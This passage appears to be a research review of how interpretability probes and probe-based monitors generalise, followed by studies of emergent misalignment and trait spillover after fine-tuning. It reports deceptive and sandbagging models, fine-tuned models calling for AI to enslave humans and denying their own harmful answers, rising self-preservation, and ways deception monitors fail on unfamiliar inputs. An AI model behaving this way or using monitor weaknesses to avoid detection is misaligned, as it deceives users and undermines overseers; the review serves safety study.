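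Adding a few negated statements to the training data does not fix this probe. If they make up a share p of each class, θ becomes (2, 4 − 8p), and the score for "Paris is not in Australia" is 16p − 6, which is positive only if more than 37.5% of the statements are negated. Dividing each component of θ by that coordinate's variance within a class can work much better. With 10% negated statements, the second coordinate has a variance of 1.44 within each class. If the first has a variance of 0.1, the weights are 20 and about 2.2, and that statement's score is about 15.6. But if the training data contain no negated statements, this adjustment does not help, because nothing in the data separates the two coordinates.

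### Why a probe fails in a new setting

A probe may fail because it learned a correlate of the concept, as in this example. It may also fail because the network encodes the concept along a different direction in the new setting, has no such concept, or has not computed whether the concept applies to this input.

Researchers can partly separate these causes by fitting a fresh probe to labelled examples from the new setting. If the fresh probe works, the activations contain the information, and researchers can then look for one direction that works in both settings. If one exists, the original probe used the wrong direction. If not, the network probably encodes the concept differently in the two settings. If the fresh probe fails, the network may lack the concept, or it may encode it non-linearly or at another layer or token. A fresh probe can also succeed by relying on a new correlate, so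 its success doesn't prove that the network has the concept.

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe in the table would get 0 on negated statements, because it ranks every false one above every true one.

### Truth

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in a real model. They fitted probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using true and false statements of increasing difficulty. The factual statements ranged from simple facts about cities, through negated and paired facts, to claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. The arithmetic statements had one operation, as in "37 + 15 = 52", or two or three.

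Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on other simple facts from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated facts. In the middle layers the same kind of probe began to work on both. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses with negation, and how much along one that does not. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7 and about equal at layer 12. After that, the direction that does not reverse became dominant. Layer 12 seems to be a transitional stage in the model's processing, and it was the only layer examined by an earlier study that concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space.

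Probes sometimes transferred very well between subjects. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on average across the simple, negated and paired facts. A direction that tracked only whether a city and country belong together would have failed on the negated facts, so the arithmetic probes must have tracked something closer to truth. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly.

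The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers first asked the model whether the statement was correct, probes trained on one-step and two-step arithmetic scored 1.0 and 0.96 on the same facts. For these factual tasks, the directions fitted with and without the question were almost at right angles. This suggests that the model encodes truth differently when asked about it, though quite different directions can sometimes separate the same points. Stronger evidence is that probes fitted without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was added.

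Probes failed more seriously on harder statements. A probe trained on counting two cities scored 0.57 on counting five, while a fresh probe scored 0.82 on the same task, so the network contained some information about truth that the original probe missed. Counting two cities may have been a misleading training task, because a model can do it by checking two facts without counting. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. When the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct, even a probe trained on three operations scored only 0.59 on new statements of the same kind.

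The model may never have computed whether those three-step statements were true. To judge "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", it has to do three calculations and a comparison in one forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer these questions correctly, so their results do not show whether it lacked the answer or encoded it in a way that a linear probe misses. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the drop.

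### Deception

A direction for deception would help detect models that mislead their users. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the same Llama model's honest and deceptive responses in role-playing scenarios. On three other datasets, the probe scored 0.874 (Insider Trading Confirm), 0.706 (Insider Trading Report), and 0.606 (sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability).

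To find out why the probe did worse on the last two, the researchers reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Probes trained on each test dataset within this space scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the space contained enough information to recognise deception. The researchers then used labelled test examples to search for a small group of components on which a probe would transfer well, but always fitted the probe's weights to the role-playing data.

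| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe using between 8 and 15 components nearly matched one trained on the test data. This is good evidence that the original probe relied on correlates, because a direction learned from role-playing could work in the other settings once the misleading components were removed. The components the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set.

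The third row depends on test labels, which a monitor would not have on unfamiliar data, so the second row is a more realistic measure of what a monitor could achieve. For each component, a language model described how the role-playing examples with the highest values differed from those with the lowest, then rated how general the difference seemed. A probe using only the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one source of training data.

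### Language proficiency

Some concepts may have no common direction. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested whether models represent how well a person writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 learners' texts from nine collections in seven languages, with levels from beginner to advanced. They trained five kinds of probe on seven models and measured the probes' agreement with the labels on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large mistakes count more than small ones.

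When the test texts came from the same mixture of collections as the training texts, the average agreement was 0.587. When the researchers left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 0.379. The drop also occurred with non-linear probes and larger models. A baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes beat it by 0.141 on familiar collections but by only 0.043 on new ones, so most of their advantage over the baseline did not transfer.

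A probe could improve its score by recognising the language or the essay topic, because proficiency levels differed between collections. In the Italian collection, for example, only 2 of 806 texts were above the lower intermediate level, whereas most texts in one English collection were. The labels may also have reflected different standards of proficiency. Some collections averaged the judgements of three raters, one used the level of the course a student attended, and another converted rankings by 37 people into levels. A probe that measured proficiency perfectly by one standard would still disagree with labels based on another. The drop from 0.587 to 0.379 therefore partly reflects differences in labelling, as well as what the models represent.

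### Do sparse-autoencoder features transfer better?

A probe starts with a concept that people have chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network that converts an activation vector x into a long list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x as Dz. The columns of D are the features' directions, and together they are called a dictionary. Training minimises

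‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few features. Many researchers hoped that these features would match the concepts the model really uses. A probe that relied on a few of them would then have less opportunity to learn accidental correlates.

In the largest comparison, ordinary logistic-regression probes generally did better on unfamiliar inputs than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 datasets, eight of which had test examples that differed from the training data. For instance, some examples were in another language, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. One autoencoder probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", relied partly on a feature for objects and materials used in scientific experiments,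 which shows that even a feature with a clear meaning can be merely correlated with what the probe is meant to detect.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same in March 2025 when they trained probes to recognise harmful requests. They tested the probes on requests from other datasets, disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. The ordinary probes were almost perfect. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features learned the training examples well but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

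The most favourable result comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained probes to find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to a Japanese company's AI agent. It trained them on synthetic messages, to protect users' privacy, and tested them on real ones. Autoencoder probes lost less accuracy than ordinary probes in this change. Goodfire suggests its result may differ from earlier ones because the change in data was larger, its autoencoder had fewer features, the probes classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and many messages were in Japanese. All of these differed at once, so the study can't show which mattered. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did at least as well as the autoencoder probes.

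*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred well to some datasets but not others. The ordinary probes it tested varied a lot with the sample of training data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features were known. Supervised probes identified these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, so current autoencoders miss some features even when the distribution doesn't change.

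Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied failures on new combinations of concepts. In their simplest case, concept 1 always occurs with concept 2 in training, and the test pairs concept 1 with concept 3. A linear probe for concept 1 can do well in training by partly tracking concept 2, and then fail the test. Autoencoders also failed on such combinations. The researchers then tried a slower method that searches afresh for the best set of features for each input. With the true dictionary of concept directions, this method was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With an autoencoder's dictionary, it did little better than the autoencoder. The main problem was therefore the directions that autoencoders learned. When the slower method learned its own dictionary, it beat linear probes with up to 500 concepts (92% against 83%) but did worse than them with more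 concepts.

They also tested this method on real language models, where it scored slightly higher than ordinary probes, averaging 95.79% against 95.62% for one model. But those tests did not include new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations from training.

Sam Marks, commenting on the DeepMind results, argued that even if activations were perfectly decomposed into understandable features, probes using a few of them might not generalise better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, a question that isn't specific to autoencoders. He thinks it is more promising to have a person inspect the features and remove irrelevant ones.

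Another commenter imagined that the model's concept is "schmarmful intent", which matches people's concept of harmful intent in almost every case. An autoencoder that found this concept would detect harmful intent less well than an ordinary probe, but it would describe the model more accurately. A probe's score on new cases measures agreement with human labels, so a low score could mean either that the probe captured the model's concept badly or that it captured the concept well and the concept differs slightly from people's.

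### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

Even a probe that works in every setting may read information that the network does not use. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple case in which one layer separates two kinds of input perfectly, but the next layer's weights are all zero, so the difference can't affect the output. Freiesleben's second condition, that altering the representation must disrupt the concept's role in the predictions, therefore needs a separate test.

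Researchers test this by intervening on the activations. In steering, they add a direction w to the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h + a‖h‖w,

where a sets the strength and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If adding a truth direction makes the model more likely to choose true answers, that direction affects its behaviour. A strong enough push in any direction will change the output, so researchers need a control for general disruption.

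Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions that had equal side effects, measured by how much each one changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, they calculated a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. A very large λ gives the difference of means. A smaller one adjusts more for variation, like the improved probe in the Paris example.

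In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best for steering. The best probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98, while the difference of means scored only 0.60 to 0.89. For steering, directions closer to the difference of means worked best. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than the difference of means. When the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. The difference between the best reading and steering directions was more robust, appearing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

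An example with two coordinates shows why this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is the concept (1 or −1) plus the length of the text, and the second is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1) and its score equals the concept. But if texts with and without the concept have similar lengths, they differ on average only in the first coordinate. Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept.

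Steering with the difference of means can also go wrong. In the Paris example the difference is (2, 4), so adding it would mostly change whether the city and country seem to belong together.

Steering along the same direction can also have a large effect on some inputs and very little on others. Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models towards the state they were in before questions they could not answer correctly. Among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, the share it replaced with "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with only 2 to 5 points among wrong answers it gave consistently.

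In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction matter to a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and divided a known truth probe into autoencoder features. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

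Removing features that appeared on both lists switched the model's answer between "true" and "false" for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe used changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements held back from the ranking, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. In one test, 86 answers went from "true" to "false" and only 4 went the other way, so removing the features mainly made the model less likely to answer "true" and did not make it more honest.

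### Monitors built on probes

A monitor only has to detect a behaviour, so it can use a feature that correlates with the behaviour without causing it. But that correlation can fail in a new setting, and the monitor will then fail even though the model behaves as before. Causal tests can help developers choose features whose correlation with the behaviour is less likely to fail, though a good steering direction may still be a poor detector.

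Developers should test a monitor on kinds of situations that they left out of its training entirely. In the proficiency study, testing on a random split of the texts would have given an average score of 0.587 without showing that the probes would do much worse on a new collection. Even several tests on left-out kinds of situations cover only some of the settings where a monitor will be used. Someone who had tested Yoo and Skapars' probe only on Insider Trading Confirm would have expected it to do well on sandbagging too.

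The training data should also include cases that separate the concept from its likely correlates. The DeepMind team's training set included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count its words. The team also removed differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples. These choices probably help explain why their ordinary probes handled new jailbreaks so well, although those jailbreaks were still the same general kind of disguise. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) similarly emphasises the range of cases in the training data rather than how hard the concept is.

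Real examples of serious misbehaviour may be rare, so Tyagi and Heimersheim tested spam probes trained with only 1 to 10 spam emails. Using all 1,750 available ordinary emails, instead of only as many as there were spam emails, raised the average AUROC on other emails by 0.045. It made little difference on text messages, where the probes caught slightly less spam at a fixed rate of false alarms. Adding a language model's imitations of the spam emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. But performance got worse when there were 10 or 20 times as many imitations as real spam emails, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style.

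A probe can have a perfect AUROC in a new setting and still miss every deceptive response, because AUROC measures only how the probe ranks cases. Suppose that honest responses score between 1 and 2 in training and deceptive ones between 3 and 4, so the developers flag any response that scores above 2.5. If every score is 2 points lower in a new setting, the probe still ranks every deceptive response above every honest one, so its AUROC is 1, but no response is flagged. Developers therefore need to check the threshold as well as the ranking, which requires some labelled examples from the new setting.

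Without labelled examples, a monitor could at least look for signs that an input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that sparse autoencoders need more features to describe out-of-distribution inputs and often reconstruct them less accurately. A person could review inputs with high reconstruction error. The error would not show whether the probe's answer was wrong, since many inputs are unfamiliar in ways that do not affect the concept.

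Some of the responses a monitor checks will have no agreed label. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and they left the ambiguous ones out of their tests. A deployed monitor can't leave such responses out, so its developers have to decide how it should treat them, for example when a statement is literally true but misleading.

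## How trained traits and values carry over to new situations

Developers need monitors partly because training a model to do one thing can change how it behaves elsewhere. The CoinRun agents continued to pursue the wrong goal in new levels. With a language model's traits, the danger is often that training affects the model's behaviour much more broadly than developers intended.

### Training on insecure code

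In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case 6,000 coding requests with answers. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and nothing in the dataset mentioned the flaw. On new coding requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

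The researchers did not expect the model's answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers called for AI systems to enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. They call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful or contrary to what developers and users want. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. It also depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% rate fell to 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance.

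Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. One was trained on secure code, and another on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code changed. The researchers therefore suggest that the broad misalignment depends on the intent that the answers seem to show.

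Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed that instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model was also misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Similarly, asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

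The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user whenever possible", much as a person's past sums fit both plus and quus. The broader lesson is a mistake given what the researchers were trying to teach, but the examples don't rule it out, so something else must explain why a model moves towards it.

### Inferring a character

One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about who is speaking. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by and about many kinds of people and fictional characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. On this account, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people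 to be malicious, so training a model to do this makes its other answers more malicious too.

In the most literal version of this account, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule:

new odds of "malicious" = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful).

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 1,000. A malicious programmer inserts a flaw 50% of the time, and a helpful one makes such a mistake 5% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds by 10, so three answers make them even and six make them 1,000 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, so the odds would not change. This explains the third comparison. It also explains "inoculation prompting", in which developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the Assistant.

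The same calculation suggests that the literal version is too simple. After 6,000 examples the model should have almost no doubt, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on the selected questions. This could be because the inferred character is careless, sarcastic or hiding its malice, but then the account needs to specify which. Marks and colleagues think the literal version is somewhat too strong and leave open how much of a model's behaviour its character explains.

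Nadaf contrasts this account with one that doesn't involve a character. In that account, training changes whichever weights help the model write insecure code, and the broad change is a by-product because some of those weights also affect other behaviour.

### Evidence for the character account

If models learn a general character from their training answers, the effects of training on malicious answers should spread further than those of training on wrong ones. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an "evil" character. Two models fine-tuned on these answers became far more misaligned than versions trained on incorrect advice, which scored near zero for misalignment. They also kept their general knowledge, while the versions trained on incorrect advice lost some.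 This is evidence that the misalignment isn't just errors spreading to new topics. But the evil answers were openly malicious, so the models could have copied the malice without inferring anything. Other researchers have produced misalignment rates of up to 40% with bad medical, financial or sporting advice, so the near-zero result may depend on how the wrong answers were written or scored.

Nadaf looked for a reckless character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 is complete overlap and random sets would score about 0.0008. Most of the overlap lay outside the directions for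 writing style.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The character representation therefore existed before the fine-tuning and could affect behaviour, as the account predicts.

However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked learning from the training altogether, not just its generalisation. The most important comparison also failed to replicate in Nadaf's model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the same code presented as educational led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The code's apparent intent slightly affected the first training step but did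 not have the expected effect on the model's later answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to study four models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. Fine-tuning on human-written documents with related content did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The content may have to appear as the Assistant's own answers to cause misalignment, which would fit the character account, but the phrasing of model-written text may also matter.

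### One character or several?

A model fine-tuned on harmful data can give harmful answers and still describe itself as aligned, which would be unexpected if fine-tuning selected a single malicious character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one. But when each version gave ten answers per question, the legal and security versions gave at least one harmful answer to 92% and 97% of questions, about as many as the first group.

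The insecure-code version also failed to recognise its worst answers. When it had to identify which of two answers was its own, it was right 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. A deceptive character might deny its harmful answers too, so this doesn't refute the character account. But if both confession and denial count as signs of a malicious character, a model's reports about itself can't test the account.

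Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to portray characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play 100 people and rate 30 items about morality from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave an extreme rating (0 or 5) 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a model repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Insecure code makes it worse, which suggests that this training weakens the model's ability to play any character consistently, as well as changing which character it plays.

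Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give the strongest evidence against a complete switch. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared at many layers. When they instead told a model to act as an evil character, its answers showed no such trend.

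Changing the format of the training data reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even when the content stayed the same. For example, Li and colleagues took a dataset of answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote the answers as Python functions that returned the same sentences. Taking a "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code and removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned.

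These results are still consistent with a weaker version of the character account, in which a model could learn a character that appears mainly in certain contexts, much as people behave differently at work and at home. Betley and colleagues produced an extreme case, a model that was misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. But predicting behaviour then requires knowing how far a context can change before the character disappears. Distance in the original model's activations may be more useful for that than reasoning about the character.

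### Spillover among 24 traits

Emergent misalignment is a single, dramatic case. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured side effects more systematically, using 24 traits that ranged from cooperation and care for animals to narcissism and power-seeking. They tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
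- eight examples placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score highest for the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has had only pretraining), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Some combinations were left out, for instance because a base model has no system prompt. That left 240 runs. In 24 of them, training did not strengthen the target trait enough for the run to count.

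Spillover from trait A to trait B is B's score after the researchers strengthen A, minus its score before. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each score s to

ln[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)],

averaged the results over the test questions and divided by a measure of their usual spread. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so on a single question a rise from 90 to 96 counts about as much as one from 50 to 72. The spillover onto other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the trait being trained.

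The researchers then tested methods for predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. They compared each method's ranking of the side effects with the actual ranking, so a correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right and 0 means it was no better than chance.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with spillover from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
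| The average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

Putting examples in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well for the base version of Qwen (0.67) but poorly for the finished version (0.16). Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the results from the trait definitions and test questions, and its forecasts did not clearly improve when it was told to reason from the character account or any other theory. A small experiment with a system prompt predicted the results better than any of its forecasts.

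The third row shows that much of the spillover depended little on which trait was being trained. Whatever the target, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more often, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. These changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the finished model and its base version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to undo some of the earlier training that turned the base model into an assistant.

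Training some apparently good traits had bad side effects in all three models. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness by 0.52. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training in rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57. Cooperation and agreeableness tend to go together in people, so predictions from psychology got the direction of the change in agreeableness wrong. Part of the increase in compliance may come from the general drift away from refusals. Still, anyone who hopes to extend human values to new situations by training good traits, as Armstrong's programme might, would have to check for such side effects.

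A statistical analysis of the side effects across 19 traits found three groups of traits that tended to change together in every model. The first contained narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user tended to rise as punitiveness and spite fell. The third contained honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Together the groups accounted for about half of the variation, and they partly resemble dimensions of human personality, as expected under the character account.

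### Why the training method matters

Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of fine-tuning and GRPO had a correlation of only 0.42, well below the 0.71 for fine-tuning on different models. This conflicts with a strong version of the character account, which predicts that the way a model acquires a trait should not matter much. If both methods make a model more power-seeking, both should have selected a power-seeking character, along with that character's other traits. Each combination was run only once, so differences between runs could have lowered both correlations, but they would not explain why changing the method mattered more than changing the model.

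A defender of the account could reply that the two methods provide different evidence about the character. The fine-tuning examples came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their style may have suggested traits that nobody meant to teach, whereas GRPO rewarded the model's own answers. Two characters can both seek power and have little else in common. The examples' style could also help explain the 0.71, because all the models learned from the same examples. Hunter and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate the effects of the data from those of the training process.

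The reply is reasonable, but accepting it removes much of the strong version's appeal, because an engineer could no longer predict side effects from the target trait and a knowledge of people alone. The engineer would also need to know what every incidental feature of the data implied about the speaker. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the account points in the right direction but is far from complete, which fits their evidence.

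### From one topic to another

The spread of a single trait from one topic to others may be easier to predict. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, such as medicine, then measured how often the same trait appeared on others, such as cooking or do-it-yourself. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. The results for each pair of topics lay close to a line:

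Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should give them to about 31% of do-it-yourself questions, and a model that gives them to 84% of medical questions should give them to 50% of do-it-yourself questions.

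Lines fitted to all five models together explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison. In a harder test, fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe answers. For one pair of topics, from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

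Ordinary ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, mostly reduced unsafe answers on new topics by making the model learn less of the behaviour on the training topic. Changing only the last three layers let a model learn to give unsafe answers on the training topic with less of the behaviour spreading to new ones. This did not work for sycophancy, which appeared on the new topics about as often as on the training topic.

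An engineer can use such a line only after measuring several models on both topics. It doesn't predict which unmeasured topics the trait will carry over to, or which other traits will change.

### The same training at different checkpoints

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of models saved during the pretraining of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two openly documented model families. In one test, the model saw a series of worked sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then had to solve a sum whose answer broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of such sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout.

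The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code and measured the probability of choosing misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The fine-tuning raised this probability at some checkpoints and slightly lowered it at others, and the direction changed repeatedly during pretraining. They suspect that the representations linking insecure code to a bad character break and recover. This is plausible given another of their tests, in which the 32B model received harmless facts about Hitler as if they were about itself. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, it consistently gave his name about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required connecting further facts about him swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

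A single training step hardly changed these behaviours, so the swings were not just noise between updates. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general and superficial methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which the model uses. If so, the prior a model gets from pretraining can change a good deal between checkpoints.

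### Do the findings conflict?

The findings of Hunter, Mukherjee and Wen and their colleagues are compatible because they concern different changes. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one trait across topics, while Hunter and colleagues followed the effects of one trait on others. A model's unsafe medical advice could predict its unsafe cooking advice very well but be little help in predicting whether it will claim to be sentient. Both studies also found that results from some models help predict the results of another, at least when the training data are the same.

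The checkpoint results are harder to reconcile with a line that different models share. If the line slopes upwards, a model that learns less of the harmful behaviour should become only slightly more misaligned elsewhere, but some of Wen and colleagues' checkpoints were safer than the model was before the training.

But Mukherjee and colleagues studied five finished assistants that learned from ordinary questions and answers, while Wen and colleagues studied unfinished models that learned from code. Li and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary questions are far from code, so the average effect on those questions may be small and its direction easier to reverse. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a series of checkpoints on bad medical advice and plot them against the shared line. If the checkpoints fell far from the line, it would describe finished assistants and not language models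 in general.
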